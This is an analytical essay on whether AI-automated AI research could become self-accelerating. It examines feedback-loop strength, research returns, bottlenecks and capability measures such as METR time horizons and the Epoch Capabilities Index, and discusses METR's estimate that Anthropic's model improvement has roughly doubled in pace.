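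1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If AI improves only A₂, then A approaches A₁ and can't pass it. The table starts with both at 2 and keeps A₁ fixed.

| A₂ | Overall efficiency, A | Gain in A from 1% more A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 200 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Progress may accelerate initially, but the first process soon accounts for nearly all the cost, so further improvements to the second hardly matter. If nobody improves the first process's efficiency, A₁, progress reaches a ceiling. If people had been doubling both efficiencies every year and continue to double A₁, the spurt puts the laboratory just one year ahead of where it would have been.

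A process can also be close to its natural limit. If a kernel uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient on that chip. If every process in training were at half its limit, perfecting them all would only double overall efficiency. But other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

Another spurt could follow if AI became good at improving the neglected process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

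### Work that only people can do

By the same arithmetic, if people must still do the tasks that now take a tenth of research time, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. As with complements, this limits the speed of progress, and progress stalls if ideas keep getting harder to find.

But the share of tasks that only people can do may shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage with each 1 per cent improvement in AI. If the share falls from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the greatest possible speed-up rises from 10-fold to 20-fold and then 40-fold. Whether the loop accelerates then depends on how fast the share shrinks. A company or government could keep the limit in place by requiring people to review every important change, even when AI could do the review.

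### Retraining

Many improvements reach the AI systems doing the research only after the laboratory has trained a new model, which can take three months or more. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that this would delay an acceleration but not prevent it. It estimates, with wide uncertainty, that software must double in efficiency about five times before research runs twice as fast. For each round of improvement to take half as long, training must also take half as long, which the laboratory can achieve by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. The pace of improvement then doubles after every six doublings in efficiency instead of every five, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

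The delay is larger if automation arrives suddenly, before training runs have become shorter. In a simple simulation that starts with a 100-day training run and software progress at ten times its present pace, retraining stretches the explosion from about 5 months to 16. With a 30-day run, the explosion takes about twice as long as without retraining. Forethought measures these times up to the point where capability becomes infinite, so the ratios are more informative than the durations. The calculation also assumes that training can keep getting shorter. If it can't, the minimum generation time will eventually limit how often the loop can repeat.

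Some improvements don't require a new model. Better tools, better prompts and cheaper ways to run an existing model can take effect immediately, and a laboratory can repeatedly train the same model further. Chan and colleagues describe this as a way to avoid long training runs but say it is unclear how far it can go.

### Data

AI models have learned mostly from human writing and demonstrations. Once AI surpasses the best human researchers, people can no longer give it better examples of research to copy. New methods cause a related problem, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If an AI invented a new technique, no such material would exist for it, and a model that needs many examples would be worse at using it.

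AI can produce the missing data by thinking for longer, writing its own examples and learning from tasks with checkable answers, but this takes time and computing power. Forethought argues that this would lengthen every stage by about the same proportion, which would slow the loop without stopping the acceleration. If successive rounds would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50 per cent increase makes them 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each round still takes half as long as the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

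This conclusion depends on the penalty staying roughly constant. If data problems made the first round 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each would take 18 months, and the rounds would stop getting shorter. That could happen if each new method needed much more material than the last, or needed results from slow physical experiments. Chan and colleagues think this is less of a problem for AI research than for biology, because AI agents can test many changes quickly on a computer.

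### Power and bandwidth

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives limits on the speed of improvement from the physical limits of a data centre. Power supply and cooling limit how much the data centre can compute, and memory and bandwidth limit how quickly it can store and move data. By the laws of physics, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre can't erase more than about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second, however good its chips.

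If such limits keep the speed of improvement below some constant, capability can grow at most in a straight line, which is a stall. But a limit on power doesn't necessarily limit the speed of improvement. Better algorithms may get more improvement out of each calculation, so progress could accelerate for a time in a data centre whose electricity use never changed. Algorithms must have limits too, and Chan and colleagues accept that r will eventually fall below 1 for this reason, but they don't know how much progress is possible first. In its simulation of a software explosion, Forethought assumed that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, at least a million-fold, before reaching effective limits.

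### Lambert's argument from friction

Nathan Lambert predicts roughly linear progress in his Interconnects essay. He bases this on many small losses that add up to what he calls "lossy self-improvement", rather than on any single hard limit.

An acceleration could slow because AI can automate only a narrow part of research. An agent can work to improve a single score, such as how well a model predicts text, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which Lambert thinks is much harder to automate. He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions and somebody must direct them. One researcher can manage three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. People will also continue to decide who gets computing power worth billions of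 dollars, and those decisions involve company politics.

These frictions are plausible, but they wouldn't make progress linear if they stayed constant. If friction cut the gain in each round from 20 per cent to 10, growth would be slower but still exponential. For progress to be linear, the percentage gain must keep shrinking as capability rises. Lambert argues that losses do grow, because more agents bring more repetition and more advanced systems are harder to improve. He cites experience of building models and the history of earlier attempts to automate model design, but he doesn't estimate how quickly the losses grow.

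The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the intuition of a few top researchers will remain the final bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, AI can already predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. If AI can also direct other agents, it matters less that a person can think of only so many tasks. The agents may still duplicate one another's work, and people may still be slow to hand over the largest computing budgets.

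## Does the answer depend on how capability is measured?

Whether progress looks linear, as Lambert predicts, depends partly on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players. But Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, and that the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. On the usual scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so (leaving draws aside) a lead of d points gives odds of

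10^(d/400) to 1.

A lead of 120 Elo points gives odds of 10^0.3, or about 2 to 1. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 120 points a year.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 240 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the answer depends on the measure. The program's rating rises in a straight line, so by that measure it stalls. Its odds of winning double every year, so by that measure it diverges. Its probability of winning converges to 100 per cent.

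The growth exponent p therefore depends on the scale, and is 0 for the rating but 1 for the odds. Squaring the measure moves p halfway towards 1, so 1.1 becomes 1.05 and 0.9 becomes 0.95. This keeps p on the same side of the threshold at 1, whereas taking a logarithm can move it across.

### What a logarithm can hide

The earlier loop that squares its level every year has levels of 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, which is faster than exponential growth. The base-2 logarithms of those levels are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is exponential growth. Taking logarithms again gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is linear growth.

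Singular growth, which passes every finite level before a fixed date, can't disappear in this way. In the earlier example with p = 2, the level becomes infinite after two years. Its base-2 logarithm reaches 1 after one year, 2 after a year and a half and 3 after a year and three quarters. The logarithm is only 7.6 after 1.99 years, but it too becomes infinite at two years, because it passes any number N when the level passes 2^N.

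Ord calls two measures *similar* if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If growth is singular on one measure, it is singular on every similar measure. This also holds for loops with separate rounds, because the time each generation takes doesn't depend on the scale used for capability. Whether growth is faster than exponential matters more in practice, but the answer can differ between similar measures.

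### A harmless infinity

Measures that aren't similar can disagree even about whether capability becomes infinite. Suppose an AI agent makes a mistake in 10 per cent of its steps, and its developers cut that rate by one percentage point a month. Its reliability rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent over ten months. The average number of steps between mistakes is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine months and infinite after ten. This second measure follows the power law with p = 2 exactly, but it becomes infinite only because the agent has stopped making mistakes.

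Engineers call this kind of measure the mean time between failures. Ord compares its infinity to the one at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description. Physicists took decades to establish that Schwarzschild's infinity there came from the choice of coordinates.

An infinite mean time between failures wouldn't necessarily speed up research, because it measures how long a system can go without a mistake, not how fast it works. Ord argues that even unlimited computing power might leave today's kinds of AI model weak at tasks with no clear way to score the result.

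### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, one of the two most widely used measures of AI progress, somewhat resembles a mean time between failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a large set of software tasks, mostly by paying them to attempt the tasks. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve for how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50 per cent.

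A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

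Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. The agent's 50 per cent horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks, and its 80 per cent horizon would be about 39 minutes. If its failure rate fell to zero, its horizon would be infinite. Ord notes that such an agent would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

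The time horizon has tended to grow exponentially. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR (2026) got the same result in January with a larger task set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

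But a tenfold increase in the horizon is a bigger improvement at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that improved steadily would therefore appear to speed up in the easier range and slow down after it. Today's leading models are well past that range.

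By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) said that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had affected older ones less. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

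The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the true doubling time could differ from the estimate, but this possible bias remains untested.

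METR extended the test in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly …* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon is therefore most informative about work that a program can check.

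### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other widely used measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and choose the values that best fit the formula

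score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Easy benchmarks distinguish among weak models and hard ones among strong models, and scores from models tested on both put the benchmarks on a common scale. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

This is the Elo formula with benchmarks as the opponents. Each extra point of capability multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor. The zero is arbitrary, as in Elo, because adding 10 to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The size of a point is arbitrary too. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

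Percentage changes in the index are therefore meaningless. GPT-5's score is 15 per cent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but if Epoch AI had set the two models at 30 and 50, the difference would be 67 per cent. An elasticity is a ratio of percentage changes, so it can't be calculated directly from the index. Cunningham and colleagues instead measure capability as e^ECI. Moving the index's zero point multiplies every value of e^ECI by the same number, which leaves percentage changes unchanged.

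Scores on the ECI tend to rise in a straight line over time. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on the scale of their original fit. They also found that the time horizon is roughly proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is the score on that scale. A gain of 0.55 points therefore multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. A straight line on the ECI and an exponential in the time horizon can thus describe the same progress.

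The rate of measured progress can change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that progress on the ECI became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found a similar speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025. Comparing the pace in different years assumes that a one-point gain represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as lower down.

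The index is least reliable at the top. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. If a model answered nearly everything correctly, its scores would set a lower limit on its capability but no upper limit until someone wrote harder tests. A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

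Neither measure translates easily into success at real work. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the 33-fold gap were constant, the horizon on real work would lag by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling, but would grow just as fast. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026. If so, the two horizons follow different growth curves, but the evidence covers only four months at one company.

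### Narrow and broad capabilities

The gap between benchmarks and real work may also affect the loop. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so broad capabilities don't appear in the condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency squares every year, going 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, and narrow capability matches it. Broad capability also needs data from the outside world, such as the results of medical trials, and can't exceed the amount of data available. If that amount goes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, so does broad capability. Narrow capability diverges, while broad capability stalls at linear growth.

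A 1 per cent gain in efficiency at first raises broad capability by 1 per cent, but adds nothing once data are the limit. Broad capability accelerates only if feedback in the narrow loop is strong enough to offset the rate at which this benefit shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues call that rate of change a *superelasticity*. If the speed of algorithmic progress has an elasticity of 1.1 to the level of efficiency, a superelasticity of −0.2 brings the total below 1, to 0.9, so broad capability doesn't accelerate even though efficiency does.

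Such a split could arise because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can in coding and much of mathematics. METR's results on judgement tasks fit this explanation. But METR has also found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the horizons differ greatly in length. This suggests that those fields were behind but had not stalled.

Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. Research on AI also needs judgement, for example to design a useful evaluation or choose a research direction, so the weaknesses that hold back broad capabilities could slow the narrow loop too. Progress in the narrow loop could also spread to broad capabilities. An AI that was good only at optimising algorithms might discover how models could learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce.

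### What doesn't depend on the scale

Loop strength doesn't change with the units of capability or under any smooth change of scale, including a logarithm, because capability is only an intermediate step. Loop strength depends on how much research effort rises when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, and how much efficiency the extra effort brings. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly follows a gain in the ECI through AI labour and total research effort to a further gain in the ECI, so the size of an ECI point doesn't affect the result.

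Whether capability accelerates still depends on the scale. Using Epoch AI's data, and treating better algorithms as equivalent to more computing power, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises e^ECI by about 6.5 per cent. Each doubling of efficiency then adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. If each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last, the index climbs about 7 per cent faster each time. A rise from 150 to 154.5 is 3 per cent, so the elasticity is about 2.3, well above the threshold of 1. If GPT-5 were set at 50 instead of 150, the same rise would be 9 per cent and the elasticity would be 0.8, below the threshold, even though the loop strength would be the same.

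Generation times and the cost of completing a fixed task also need no capability scale, since they are measured in months and dollars, but someone must still choose the task. Loop strength involves a similar choice, because measuring algorithmic efficiency requires deciding which kind of performance counts. The choice matters because algorithms may be improving faster at writing code than at work that is harder to check.

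## How strong is the feedback now?

Loop strength is the product of r (the returns to software research), the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of capability to better algorithms. By late 2026, researchers had many estimates of r and a reasonable one of how capability responds to better algorithms. They still had little more than self-reports on how research effort responds to better AI.

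### Returns in older kinds of software

The best data on r come from chess. In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for several kinds of software, including Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate how many Elo points each change adds. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out their results. To measure efficiency, Erdil and colleagues worked out how much extra computing time would have produced the same Elo gains. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.54 to 1.12. The r for Stockfish was probably below 1, but the data don't rule out a value above 1.

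Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. For each field, it had only an average rate of progress over several years, and it measured effort by the number of people who wrote relevant papers. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but never by a statistically significant margin. Two of the fields also fit the theory poorly, because the vision data measure the cost of training and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a system needs, and neither measures how many more AI researchers a given chip could run. Epoch AI gives Stockfish the most weight, and finds the returns to software research high compared with those in the whole American economy, where r is about 0.25 to 0.32.

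Forethought's 2025 simulation of a software explosion used a median r of 1.2 for AI, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on adjusted evidence from computer vision. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58 per cent chance of being above 1.

### Why smooth growth hides r

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady percentage rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. But small disagreements about either rate matter a lot. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve. The table shows the r that each implies if research effort triples every year.

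| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pretraining, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | pretraining, largest models | 0.83 |
| 3 times | pretraining | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | all of training | 1.14 |
| 10 times | all of training | 2.10 |

The growth of effort is also uncertain. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year. If total effort only doubled each year, every r in the table would be 1.58 times as large.

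More years of the same data wouldn't help much. Effort and efficiency both grew smoothly, so a longer record would still give only one slope for each on a logarithmic chart. The computing power used for training also grew smoothly over the same years, so it could have produced some of the gains that the calculation treats as the result of research.

A sudden change would be more informative. If a laboratory doubled its research staff in a month, progress would immediately become 2^λ times as fast, and how quickly that boost faded would show the value of β. Stockfish's developers recorded their tests and gains often enough to show short-term ups and downs, which is one reason the chess estimate is better than the others.

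The shortcut also fails when progress is accelerating. Efficiency hasn't yet caught up with the latest rise in effort, so dividing the two growth rates underestimates r.

### Fifteen per cent per index point

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used these figures to roughly estimate the loop's strength. They assumed that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. Growth then accelerates by itself if doubling algorithmic efficiency more than doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent, or nearly 17 per cent with exact compounding. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

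No one has measured that effect, so they estimated an average over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear speed-up at that time. For the present, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

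4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 per cent per point. This is below the threshold and gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table repeats the calculation for several gains, with r at 1 and at the highest value in the earlier table.

| Gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength if r = 1 | Loop strength if r = 2.1 |
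|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9.1% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 8 times | 13.9% | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Changing the answer to one survey question from 4 to 1.4 cuts the loop strength to a quarter. Combining the fourfold gain with the highest estimate of r puts the loop strength above the threshold of 1, so the finding that AI research is below that threshold is also uncertain.

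This estimate may be too high, because staff reported how much faster they work, but research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the loop strength is 0.28. The estimate may also be too low, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought all of it, each recent point raised productivity by 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

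### How much are the self-reports worth?

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report. METR cited the small sample, the wording of the questions and its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

Controlled trials avoid this problem, but they have become difficult to run. METR's early-2025 trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers take 19 per cent longer on tasks, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. METR (2026) thought that programmers were probably getting more help from AI by February 2026, but called its newer data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part. Some programmers were also running several AI agents at once, so nobody could reliably tell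 how long each task took.

Code output can be counted without relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, and each implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that coding agents don't write longer code for the same job. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

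Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that by November Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models. If that gain were spread over 16 index points, the loop strength would be almost exactly 1. But the internal models are more capable than Opus 4.8, and if they are 10 points ahead of it, the gain is spread over 26 points and the loop strength is about 0.62.

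### Naam's estimate

The writer Ramez Naam used the same model and reached a more sceptical conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argued that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which means its strength is only 0.1 to 0.2.

If r is 1, a loop that weak corresponds to a gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points. That is close to the lower end of METR's survey and far below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain would give the same loop strength only if r were between about 0.18 and 0.36, much lower than the estimate for Stockfish. The disagreement is therefore more likely about how much AI helps researchers than about the returns to research.

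Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration. Six weeks later, METR published evidence that it did.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test results, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

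METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

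The interval leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis, and other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. It could also mean other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

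Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, notes that the redacted material includes the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Seeing this evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations.

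METR's access did give it more precise figures than Anthropic had published. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

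### Was it a single step?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has proposed a different cause. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report, nostalgebraist pointed out that the pace of progress at the frontier of the ECI also doubled in 2024. OpenAI's models caused that change when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025, when the change was about as large.

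So each company's pace has doubled once, and the frontier isn't moving at four times its original speed. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough to cause it. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic may have got the same speed-up from reasoning training a year later.

The data leave some room for this. Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, as Mowshowitz accepts. Adding the internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the points quite well.

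METR's judgement that AI is the main cause deserves weight because its staff saw evidence that these critics didn't. The public evidence alone establishes the acceleration at Anthropic fairly well, but doesn't establish what caused it.

### How a weak loop can double the pace

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, the loop strength could be well below 1. Suppose r is 1, and extra staff and chips triple research effort every year. Without feedback, efficiency would also triple every year. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means a ninefold gain each year, which requires research effort to grow ninefold. Staff and chips still supply a factor of three, so AI must supply the other factor of three.

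A ninefold gain in efficiency has to make AI contribute three times as much to research. Since three is the square root of nine, the elasticity is 0.5, and so is the loop strength. The pace can stay doubled while staff and chips keep growing, but it doesn't keep rising. If they stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

More generally, if all the elasticities are constant, the pace settles at

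old pace / (1 − loop strength).

This is the formula for the nuclear reactor with an outside source of neutrons. A loop strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, 0.67 triples it and 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. The formula gives a limit only when the loop strength is below 1.

The loop strength behind a doubling at Anthropic would be a little higher, because capability also depends on larger training runs. If better algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they provided two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast, and Cotra uses this range of 2.5 to 3. The corresponding loop strengths are 0.6 and 0.67. (The fourfold gain in the September calibration gave 0.56, so METR's result is roughly what that calculation would predict.)

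Cotra finds the same evidence far more alarming. If labour and experiments matter equally, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. As ideas get harder to find, the gain in labour from AI must also keep growing to hold the new pace, and Cotra guesses that it has already reached about tenfold. But a loop with a strength of 0.6 provides that growth, because each improvement in AI adds to the next year's research effort. The gain can therefore keep rising while the pace stays constant.

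None of this shows that the loop is weak. A loop with a strength of 1.2 would also reach a doubled pace on its way up, and at that moment it would look the same as a weaker loop.

### Other companies, and Anthropic's filing

Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI is much less reliable in real research than on tests. In November, Naam compared these data with a METR-style time horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from the leading models' ECI scores at the start of September. At 80 per cent success, that horizon was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. A tool that handles many short tasks can still help researchers a lot, but these figures make it harder to believe that AI already does most of the research by itself.

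OpenAI is nevertheless using far more AI labour. It reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Part of any resulting speed-up is a one-off, because the share can't exceed 100 per cent. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, for example, it can grow at most another tenfold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it defines as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects such progress and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

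Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already passed the threshold, which is a doubled pace. But a loop with a strength of 0.5 could meet that threshold.

### Choosing experiments

Even if computing power for experiments limits research, AI can speed up the loop by choosing better experiments. A test of this ability could have different models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, while the same coding agent runs every experiment so that differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison.

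If models did well, that would weaken the argument that AI will produce many ideas but lack the judgement to pick the good ones. Their rate of improvement would also give a rough figure for part of the feedback. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay, or about seven points every three months. If the efficiency of the models' experiments doubled every three months, each point would make experiments about 10 per cent more efficient. Suppose also that experiments and labour are equally important, and that AI raises the productivity of labour by 9 per cent per point, as in the fourfold case. Research effort would then rise by about 9.5 per cent per point, which is below the 15 per cent threshold.

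A figure from such a test might not apply to frontier research, where a single experiment can use much of a laboratory's chips. Efficiency also can't keep doubling forever on a fixed set of tasks, because each task needs some minimum amount of computing power.

### Measurements that could settle it

The simplest test is to keep measuring the pace of progress. Epoch AI has compared several curves with data on AI capability, including a straight line, a line with one break, a quadratic and an exponential. If Anthropic's speed-up was a single step, its index should follow a new straight line, rising about 29 points a year. If the pace smoothly doubles again over the next year, the index will rise by about 42 points. The difference would be only about three points after six months, which ordinary variation between models could hide, but 13 after a year. Tests would also have to stay hard enough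 to measure the newest models.

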